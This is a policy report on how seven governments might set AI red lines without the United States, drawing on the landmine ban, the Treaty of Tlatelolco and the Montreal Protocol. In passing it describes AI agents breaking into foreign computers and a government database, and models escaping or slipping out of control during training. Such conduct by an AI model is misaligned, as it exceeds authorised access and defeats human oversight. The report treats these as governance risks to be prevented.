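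The understanding on military AI comes closest to a red line. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But no written statement from the talks includes it, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The word "major" also leaves a large loophole, because a single strike by a drone that chose its own target might not count.

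The United States and China kept competing throughout. On 16 November, days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

These talks are both an opportunity and a risk for the other six governments. Guardrails that Trump and Xi had already accepted would be the easiest for others to adopt, and the two leaders next plan to meet at this month's summit in Florida of the G20, in which all seven governments take part. But China may see less reason to accept limits alongside the six if it can get restraint from the United States, its only serious rival, through these talks instead. A private channel between Washington and Beijing also does nothing for third countries such as Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government database.

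### The case against going ahead without Washington

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

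These limits are severe. The prohibition begins at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with more than three times the permitted amount. The two powers would form an executive council, which could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be plausible candidates because of their role in the chip industry.

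Scher and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential because a partial halt mostly helps whoever doesn't join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. By this reasoning, a halt by the seven would be worse, since it would leave out the United States, which is already ahead.

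Finke, writing about how such agreements end, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign one. If an outsider then acquired enough chips to catch up, the signatories would want a way out, so Finke suggests that they should be able to withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. In an agreement among the seven, the most important outsider, the United States, would be ahead from the first day. China would have a reason to leave as soon as it joined, and so would probably not join.

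This argument is convincing against a cap on training without the United States, but much weaker against limits on release. If a Chinese company were about to publish the weights of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, stopping it would make people safer in China, India, Brazil and the United States, even if the American government signed nothing and American companies accepted no limits. China leads in open-weight models, so an agreement that included China and covered only the release of those models would still address a large part of the danger from misuse.

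### The case for starting without it

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues made one of the fullest cases for middle powers going first. They propose that these countries form a coalition against superintelligence and use their combined economic weight to draw in others, eventually including the superpowers. The pressure on countries outside the coalition would grow with each new member.

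Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the more general argument at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". The trade disputes support him to some extent, since the EU, South Korea and India each bargained with Washington separately and each gave something up.

The coalition's best leverage would be to withhold Dutch, South Korean and Japanese chip supplies from developers that crossed a red line. But Washington built Pax Silica around these same suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines contain American components, so the United States can legally control their export, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence. It is hard to imagine these countries being the first to cut off supplies over a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

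Anton Leicht advises middle powers to govern the deployment (use) of AI and leave its builders alone, which would at least give Washington less to retaliate against. Such rules can work well for local harms, such as a chatbot that endangers children, but they work badly for a pathogen, which would cross borders even if the model that helped to make it was never on sale in Japan or Brazil. Scher and colleagues could add that deployment rules come too late for a model that escapes during training. Leicht would presumably answer that a middle power cannot prevent such an escape anyway and should not waste its influence trying.

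International lawyers offer a route that does not require Washington to sign a new treaty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that AI leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts urgent. When official talks on cyber operations stalled, Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process and published statements on how existing law applies to such operations. More than 100 leading figures in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

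Experts could write a statement on AI that builds on a rule the International Court of Justice set out in 1949, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The statement could spell out what this requires of a government whose companies' AI agents keep breaking into foreign computers. The rule already binds the United States, but governments disagree about how far it applies to cyber operations. The statement itself would not be binding, and the court usually cannot hear a case against the United States without its consent. The seven would have a better argument to put to Washington, but no limit they could enforce.

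These proposals are more compatible than the disagreements between them suggest, because they concern different stages of a model's life. The seven could agree on rules for release, testing and incident reports that apply immediately, and on a cap on training that applies only once the United States accepts the same cap. Finke also recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would decide when to relax the limits. China might accept a three-year restriction on open weights that it would refuse if it were permanent.

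Only the cap should wait for the United States. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

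## Bans made without the major powers: landmines and nuclear weapons in Latin America

The treaty against nuclear tests cannot take effect until the United States and China ratify it, but other arms treaties have taken effect without the strongest states. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. Both are good precedents for AI red lines on what people do inside a country, but much weaker ones for red lines on models, because a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that allowed it.

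### How the landmine ban got around its opponents

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches or comes near it, sometimes decades after the war has ended. Governments first tried to restrict these mines under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where decisions are made by consensus. They now discuss autonomous weapons in the same forum. In May 1996 they agreed that antipersonnel mines must be detectable and that mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves. But the mines remained legal, and states could put off these requirements for nine years.

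Canada and other governments that wanted a complete ban then started their own talks. About 50 of them met in Ottawa in October 1996, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the world to sign a treaty by the end of the following year. In the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, but the other countries refused. Axworthy recalls in BNN Bloomberg's *Ukraine and five other countries leaving Canada-led treaty that banned landmines* (2025) that President Bill Clinton came very close to signing, until the Pentagon objected.

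Delegates adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, 122 countries signed it on 3 December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). It needed 40 ratifications from any states, so no single government could delay it. Members must stop using, making, trading and stockpiling antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

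The sponsors worked quickly partly because their subject was simple. Everybody knew what a landmine was, and the ban rests on a physical test of whether a person's presence sets off the explosion. Loss of control over AI has no definition this clear.

The convention now has 162 members. Another 35 states are outside it, including China, India, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The seven governments are split over landmines, and only some of them took part in the Latin American treaty.

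| Government | Ottawa Convention | Treaty of Tlatelolco |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All 27 member states belonged until December 2025; 22 still do | France and the Netherlands accepted it for their territories in the region |
| China | Outside | Promised in 1974 to respect the zone |
| Japan | Member | Observed the negotiations |
| India | Outside | Observed the negotiations |
| Brazil | Member | Ratified in 1968; in force for Brazil since 1994 |
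| Mexico | Member | Led the negotiations; one of the first two states in the zone |
| South Korea | Outside | No part |

South Korea stayed out of the landmine ban because of its border with North Korea, and China and India stayed out because of their own long land borders. The other four of the seven agreed on a ban that these three considered too dangerous to join. China's absence would matter far more in an agreement on AI.

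### Did the ban change the countries outside it?

Trade in mines changed the most. The campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, published since 1999, had never conclusively documented a delivery of antipersonnel mines from one state to another until late 2024. At least nine countries outside the convention, including China, India, South Korea and the United States, had formally suspended exports. The convention explains only part of this, because Washington stopped exporting in 1992 and the global trade had dried up by the middle of that decade. Campaigners had stigmatized the weapon before any treaty banned it. In November and December 2024 the United States announced two deliveries to Ukraine, although its 2022 policy had ruled out such transfers. A country whose restraint is voluntary can reverse its policy in this way without breaking a promise to other governments.

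The effect on production was smaller. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. About 40 have stopped, but only four of those (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) were outside the convention. India's army received the first of 700,000 new Indian-made mines at the end of 2021. South Korea is developing a mine that artillery can scatter and plans to mass-produce it in 2030 and 2031. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists five countries that appear to be producing or developing mines: India, South Korea, Myanmar, Russia and Poland.

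Stockpiles outside the convention seem to have shrunk from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps fewer than 50 million, but much of that drop may come from a corrected estimate of China's stock. The campaign had once put China's stock at 110 million. In 2014 China told the researchers that it had fewer than five million, though it is unclear how China counted them.

The ban has had the least effect on countries that have not joined it and are at war. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the *Monitor* began, and Russia has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. At least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using mines, but no group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

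Worldwide landmine casualties fell from roughly 25,000 a year in the late 1990s to about 5,000, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *How to defend the landmine treaty*. The earlier figure is a rough estimate and the later one is a count of recorded cases, so the actual fall may have been smaller or larger. Human Rights Watch gives at least 6,929 casualties for 2025, the most since 2020, including people hurt by other abandoned explosives. Half of these were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members of the convention. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 members have cleared all the contaminated land they knew of. These results are the best evidence for the convention, and they did not depend on Russia or the United States.

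The convention has no inspectors. Members report on themselves each year, and the campaign's researchers check for omissions. The researchers have found Indian orders for mine parts in a public procurement database and posts by Ukrainian workshops that print mines in 3D. The method works because mines leave injured people and fragments behind. A training run in a private data centre leaves much less for outsiders to find. Publicity also has limits as a punishment. Greece should have destroyed its stock by March 2008 but still had 261,347 mines at the last count in the 2025 report.

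Mines were also fairly easy to give up. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". Few governments would say anything similar about frontier AI. Disapproval might deter a government from scoring its citizens, but it is unlikely to make one give up a technology it expects to determine its wealth and military strength.

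### Why five European states left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They were the first countries to withdraw. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice".

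Military need only partly explains the decision to leave. The commander in Latvia who dismissed landmines was arguing against leaving, and his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Finland's prime minister acknowledged that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more room to prepare. All five countries had condemned Russia's use of mines, and they probably also wanted to show Moscow and their own voters that they would not fight under stricter rules than the enemy.

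The exit clause gave them a reason to hurry, because a member must give six months' notice and, if it is at war when the six months end, remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made, acquired and used mines. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, argued that the country could not remain bound while its enemy had no restrictions, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026).

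Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt told Deutsche Welle, in an article carried by Último Segundo, that the five had set a dangerous precedent for other members that might one day face an extreme threat. So far no other member has followed them, and Lebanon joined in May 2026 during a conflict.

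The withdrawals also show that the EU does not always act as one on defence. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Spain publicly objected to the withdrawal of five other member states but could not stop it. An AI agreement that touched on weapons could divide the EU in the same way, with the countries nearest Russia the first to want exceptions. A red line that excluded defence, as the AI Act does, would avoid this problem but would not cover armies.

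### How Mexico began without Brazil

Brazil proposed a Latin American zone without nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the region close to a nuclear war between outside powers. Mexico did most of the work of turning the idea into a treaty. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced they were willing to sign an agreement. Mexico then spent months consulting other governments and hosted a conference in November 1964, which set up a commission to draft the treaty.

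The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, chaired the commission. García Robles (1982) recalled in *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone* that the delegates finished the articles on verification and inspection first, the reverse of the usual order in disarmament talks. They approved the whole text in February 1967, less than two years after their first session. The ministers who promised AI thresholds in Seoul in 2024 never set up a similar body.

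The hardest question was when the treaty should take effect. Brazil wanted to wait until every Latin American country, all the nuclear powers and the outside states with territory in the region had joined. It argued that the missile crisis had shown how one rogue nation could endanger all of Latin America, according to the Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2017). Mexico thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to accept such new restrictions at once, and wanted the treaty to bind each country as it ratified.

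Article 28 gave both sides what they wanted. It listed four conditions for the treaty to enter into force:

- All the countries of the region ratify it.
- All the outside states with territory there ratify a first protocol.
- All the nuclear powers ratify a second protocol.
- Every member agrees to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But any country could waive some or all of these conditions for itself, and the treaty would then bind it without them. Mexico did so, and when El Salvador followed in April 1968, the treaty took effect between the two. By April 1969, eleven countries had waived the conditions, enough to set up the treaty's agency in Mexico City. Brazil ratified in January 1968 without a waiver, so the treaty did not take effect there until 1994. Cuba was the last to join, in 2002. All 33 countries in the region now belong, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative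 notes.

This clause would suit an AI treaty among the seven. China could ratify a cap on training on condition that the United States accepted the same cap, while the EU and Brazil waived the condition and applied the cap at once. All seven would have agreed on one text, and the United States could join later without reopening it. But a waiver from a country without a frontier developer would change little in practice. In 1968 Mexico gave up a weapon it might one day have built, whereas Chinese laboratories would keep training without a cap until the United States accepted one.

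Waiting was risky in Latin America too. Brazil had ratified the treaty, but it was not yet in force there when the country began a secret military nuclear programme in the mid-1970s. Outside observers also thought Argentina might soon build a bomb.

The negotiators had also left a loophole in their definition of a nuclear weapon. The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, defines such a weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". Another article permits nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Argentina and Brazil took this as permission to develop nuclear explosives for civilian use. Mexico replied that such a device was no different from a bomb.

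Negotiators would face the same dispute over an AI model that designs viruses for vaccine research, unless they based the red line on what a model can do, regardless of its developer's purpose.

### What the nuclear powers promised

The treaty imposed fewer obligations on outside countries than on members. In one protocol, Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories in the region. They had no vote in the treaty's agency, but they did not have to accept its inspections or send it reports. In the other, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to respect the zone, not to help anyone violate it, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Britain ratified this protocol in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979.

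The United States and China both accepted legal duties under a treaty that other countries had written. An AI treaty could offer the United States a similar protocol, with no inspectors and no new agency. The American government might promise to warn members when an American system escapes, to help them investigate, and not to help companies evade members' rules. This would be more than it has promised anyone except China, with which it has agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents.

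It would still protect members less well than the nuclear protocol does. A government can promise not to fire its own missiles because it decides whether to fire them, but it cannot promise in the same way that no private company will lose control of a model or that no customer will misuse one. The nuclear powers also got something in return for their promise, a region in which no new rival would acquire the bomb. Of the seven, only China could offer Washington something comparable.

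Even compliance with the nuclear protocol was hard to check. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone aboard its ships. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so Britain's promise to the treaty's members did not protect it.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina settled their nuclear rivalry mostly outside the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Civilian governments replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1986 the two countries agreed to share information immediately after a nuclear accident, and in July 1991 they created a joint agency to account for nuclear materials. The agency's inspectors from each country check the other's facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects both. In 1994, with this system in place, both countries brought the treaty into force for themselves.

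Argentina and Brazil took five years to move from reporting nuclear accidents to each other to inspecting each other's nuclear facilities. The channels that governments now want for reporting AI incidents could begin a similar process, but probably only between countries whose relations are already improving, as Argentina's and Brazil's were. Their inspection agency strengthened the trust between them but could hardly have created it.

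Mutual inspection also worked because Brazil and Argentina each had something for the other to inspect. Hangzhou has frontier AI laboratories that Indian or Japanese inspectors could visit, but Chinese inspectors would find none in Bengaluru or Tokyo. The United States and China are more like Brazil and Argentina, since both have frontier laboratories. Two rivals within a wider treaty could have their own inspection system, as Brazil and Argentina do, and the other members would benefit.

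### Which AI red lines could start without everyone

A landmine stays more or less where a soldier puts it, so a country that clears its land is safer even if others keep laying mines. People near borders can still be at risk. Heavy rain has washed North Korean mines towards South Korea, and mines along Myanmar's border have maimed people from Bangladesh, which belongs to the convention banning landmines. AI models and the attacks they make possible travel over the internet, so the whole world can be as exposed to them as people near a border are to a neighbour's mines.

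| Red line | What a hold-out can still do to members | How well the precedents fit |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring, police facial recognition | Almost nothing; the harm falls on its own residents | Well |
| Sexual deepfakes | Produce images that reach members, whose police can still prosecute people at home | Fairly well |
| Autonomous weapons | Use them against members in a war | Poorly for states that fear an attack, as with landmines near Russia |
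| AI help with biological weapons | Supply a model that anyone can use to start an epidemic | Poorly |
| Loss of control | Let a system escape and reach computers anywhere | Poorly |

The red lines in the first two rows mostly concern how AI is used, and governments can enforce them at home. The EU's ban on social scoring, for example, protects people in Europe whatever China does. A group of willing countries could copy the Ottawa method, with a clear definition, a deadline and no veto, and let others join when they are ready. Brazil's 1960s objection is much stronger for the last two rows, where a single outsider can endanger everyone.

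A partial ban might still reduce the danger from accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing serious harm. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If four of the companies are Chinese and a red line eliminates their risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The benefit could be smaller, since American companies might take more risks if they saw an opportunity to extend their lead.

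Deliberate misuse is different, because somebody who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that is good enough and will look for the most permissive. If nine companies withhold such a model and a tenth publishes it, the nine have achieved very little. China's membership would close the most obvious source of open-weight models, but an American company could still release one at any time.

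For these dangers, members would need some way to change what outsiders do. Governments had the same problem when they tried to protect the ozone layer, because ozone-depleting chemicals do damage wherever anyone releases them. The governments therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed out of their agreement.

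## The Montreal Protocol: drawing reluctant states into a ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the man-made chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty, but several of the seven governments needed a lot of persuading. Japan and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, opposed strict controls during the negotiations, and China, India and South Korea did not join until 1991 or 1992.

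Trade restrictions, extra time to comply and funding each drew different countries into the Montreal Protocol. The seven could use some of these measures for AI, but from a much weaker position, because the United States led the ozone negotiations and would probably be the main hold-out from an AI agreement.

### A loose agreement first, then dated cuts

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments still disagreed about the danger when they adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that the convention obliged members only to take "appropriate" measures, exchange information and cooperate on research. But it let them add protocols with firm obligations later, so governments not ready to cut anything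 could still join the talks.

They added the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. In UNEP's *Article 2*, the original text as the UN Environment Programme reproduces it, developed countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989. They then had to cut it by a fifth from July 1993 and by half from July 1998. The treaty adds different chemicals together according to the damage they do:

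controlled amount = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone depletion potential)

A chemical's ozone depletion potential measures how much ozone it destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11, which has a value of 1. Halon-1301, a gas used to put out fires, has a value of 10, so one tonne of it counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

Members can speed up the cuts without a new round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adjust the schedule, and the new dates bind every member, including those that voted against, six months after official notice. Under the 1987 rule, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption. In London in June 1990, the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the five CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

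Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. According to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009), the protocol had 196 members by October 2009, but only 160 had ratified the 1999 amendment. An AI treaty would need something like the faster procedure, because a limit on computing power could be out of date before most parliaments had voted on its replacement.

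Some opponents changed their minds as the evidence improved. Benedick recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that his American negotiating team once came across an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. By the London meeting, less than three years after the signing, the European Commission was complaining that the new cuts were too slow (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990).

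### Trade restrictions, extra time and money

The treaty penalised countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade with members. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those imports too. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Members could exempt a non-member that obeyed all the limits and supplied data to prove it.

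These restrictions put the most pressure on countries that bought their CFCs abroad or exported goods containing them. They probably influenced South Korea, a large exporter of cars and household appliances. It joined in February 1992, before the ban on products took effect.

China and India could hold out longer because they made CFCs themselves. In 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). DeSombre points out that if such producers had stayed outside the protocol, non-members could have formed a separate trading bloc, and the restrictions would have been much less effective.

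The 1987 text also gave developing countries ten extra years to make the cuts, as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. This did not persuade China or India either. The extension would also have done little to protect the ozone layer. Pfluger cites a projection that demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four countries kept to the rules.

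Both governments wanted help with the cost. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee, and any vote needs a majority in both groups. The members set aside $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million of this, rising to $15 million if other large consumers joined.

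At the end of the meeting, the Chinese and Indian delegates announced that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in June 1991, the same month that members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India followed a year later.

| Government | Joined | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | March 1988 | First country to ratify |
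| United States | April 1988 | Led the push for strict controls |
| Japan | September 1988 | Opposed strict controls |
| European Community | December 1988 | Main opponent of strict controls |
| Brazil | March 1990 | Outside when the treaty took effect |
| China | June 1991 | Wanted developed countries to pay |
| South Korea | February 1992 | Outside when the treaty took effect |
| India | June 1992 | Wanted money and the right to the new technology |

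The same offer appealed to China and India for different reasons. According to Pfluger, China's government wanted its exporters to keep their foreign customers, and its environment agency expected to gain staff and influence by managing the aid. India saw fewer advantages. About two-thirds of its users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses that officials could hardly find, let alone convert, and the government feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make. India joined mainly because it would otherwise have faced the trade restrictions without any aid.

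### Results and side effects

World consumption fell by about three-quarters, from 1,159,070 tonnes in 1986 to 282,090 in 1995, according to the weighted figures in Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the treaty has since halted 99% of world production. In 2022, scientists advising the members expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

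By early 1999 developed countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund, and its committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. For 2024 to 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $965 million.

The concessions had side effects. Developing countries could legally increase production during their ten extra years, and they knew the fund would later pay them to stop. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon factory while it was building others. The committee eventually refused to fund this kind of project. Companies from developed countries also set up joint ventures in developing ones to keep producing. An AI treaty that gave newcomers a later deadline would invite the same behaviour, because a laboratory could rent a data centre in a country where the limit did not yet apply.

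Smuggling was the other problem. According to DeSombre, the industry estimated in the 1990s that up to 20% of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. Some smugglers declared that a shipment was only passing through the United States and then sold it there. AI models are easier to smuggle than CFCs, since anyone with a copy of the weights can send it abroad over the internet.

### Could the seven meet the same entry rule?

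A country that gave up CFCs on its own would have hurt its companies without saving much ozone. To prevent this, *Article 16* of the UNEP treaty required ratification by at least 11 states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, before the treaty could take effect. Governments met this condition in December 1988, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

Suppose an AI treaty used the same rule but counted computing power instead of consumption. On the UN panel's estimate, which Tanner and colleagues also cite, the United States has about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%:

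- most that countries other than the United States could reach: 15% + 10% = 25%
- required: 66.7%
- shortfall: about 42 percentage points

The treaty would not take effect even if every country except the United States ratified it. The seven have somewhat less than 25%, because part of the remaining 10% is in other countries.

A country can keep the treaty from taking effect if the threshold is higher than 100% minus its own share. The United States could block the treaty at any threshold above 25%, but China could do so only above 85%. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would therefore have a veto but China would not. The United States could also bring the treaty into force with just ten other countries, even if none of them had a large data centre.

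Other conditions would let the seven begin without the United States. The population and output figures below are approximate and come from UN and International Monetary Fund estimates.

| Condition | What the seven have | Could they meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 ratifications | 33 if each EU member state ratifies; seven if the EU ratifies on their behalf | Only if EU states ratify separately |
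| Two-thirds of computing power | At most 25% | No |
| 12% of computing power | At least 15% | Yes, but not without China |
| 40% of world population | About 46% | Yes, but not without China or India |
| 40% of world economic output | About 47% | Yes, but not without China or the EU |
| Half of world economic output | About 47% | No |

A threshold based on AI users would give a similar result to one based on population, since the seven have roughly half of the world's internet users. Population is easier to count, and it would give India more weight than computing power would.

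Lowering the threshold would start the treaty sooner but would not reassure a government that its competitors were bound by the same limit. To do that, the threshold has to be based on the activity that the red line restricts. If the red line limited the release of open-weight models, the threshold could be based on each country's share of downloads of those models. Chinese companies lead in these downloads, so the seven would have a far larger share of them than of computing power.

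The voting rule would also need to change. If adjustments required the support of members with at least half of the computing power, China could block all of them, because it has at least 15 of the 25 percentage points that the seven hold together, or 60%. The ozone treaty later switched to separate majorities among developed and developing countries. An AI treaty might require separate majorities among members with frontier developers and members without them, but China would be the only member of the first group, so it would still have a veto.

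### What could stand in for the trade restrictions

According to UNEP, by June 1990 the ozone treaty had 60 members, which accounted for more than 90% of the production and consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A country that stayed out cut itself off from nearly the whole market. With AI the proportions are almost reversed, so if the seven and the United States stopped supplying each other with models, the seven would lose access to most of the best ones.

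The seven have more power as customers. They produce about 47% of the world's economic output, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so its market adds little leverage over them. The other six produce about 30%, compared with 26% for the United States. India is already ChatGPT's second-largest market. A developer could survive without these customers, but it would struggle to explain the loss to investors who are paying for data centres because they expect worldwide sales.

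The ozone restrictions suggest how the seven could use this power. They could refuse to admit models from a developer that had crossed a red line, then extend the ban to products that run on those models. If market access for everything a developer sold depended on respecting the red lines, the rule could also cover what the company did while training a model in California, which an ordinary product rule does not. Banning goods made with a forbidden model, such as software the model had written, would be as impractical as banning circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

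The exemption for non-members that comply may be the most useful part to copy. The seven could grant it to individual companies instead of countries, so that an American developer could pass the tests and keep selling even if the United States never signed. Market access would depend on a developer's conduct rather than its nationality, which would make the rule easier to defend under trade law.

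Closing the market would hurt the seven too. If American developers withdrew, many businesses in India and Japan would have to turn to Chinese models, and both governments distrust China. The threat is therefore most credible for a narrow red line that most developers could meet with little difficulty, such as a ban on releasing models that help with biological weapons.

Chip supplies could do more damage. The shares below are industry estimates, mostly for 2025.

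| Country | What its companies supply | Share of the world market | How soon a cut-off would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips | All commercial sales (ASML) | Slowly, because existing machines keep working, though they need parts and servicing |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | About four-fifths (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Within months, because every new AI chip needs it |
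| Japan | Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings for making chips | About 90% for the most advanced chips | Within months, because factories use them up and cannot store them for long |

Japan has already tried a version of this, and its experience shows that such threats give customers a reason to rely less on the supplier. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chip materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, but the government and companies invested in other sources of supply. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

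It would also be difficult to aim the restriction at one AI laboratory. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips for Nvidia and many other companies. A cut-off would therefore affect buyers in Europe and Japan as well as the laboratory in California. To avoid this, the three suppliers would have to make chipmakers and cloud companies promise not to serve any developer on a list, and then check that they complied. Even then, American laboratories could keep using the chips they already have.

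Washington has several ways to retaliate besides the tariffs it has already used. ASML depends on American components, most chip designers depend on American software, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China and lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. It could impose similar restrictions on a European or Korean company.

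Dutch and Japanese export controls currently restrict China, not the United States. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. The Multilateral Fund gave Beijing technology in return for joining the Montreal Protocol, and the closest equivalent would be an offer to relax these controls. But Washington could block many of the sales, and better machines would help Chinese laboratories train stronger models, including dangerous ones. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can follow the Protocol's example unless they combine clearly defined payments with a credible threat of sanctions. The seven do not yet have a good way to do either with the United States, and relaxing export controls, their best offer to China, could increase the danger.

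### How well the comparison fits AI

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, industry had no ready substitutes for most uses of the chemicals, and scientists had not confirmed any loss of ozone over populated areas. The usual explanation for the treaty's success, that substitutes existed, few companies made the chemicals and the damage was measurable, therefore overstates how favourable the conditions were at the time.

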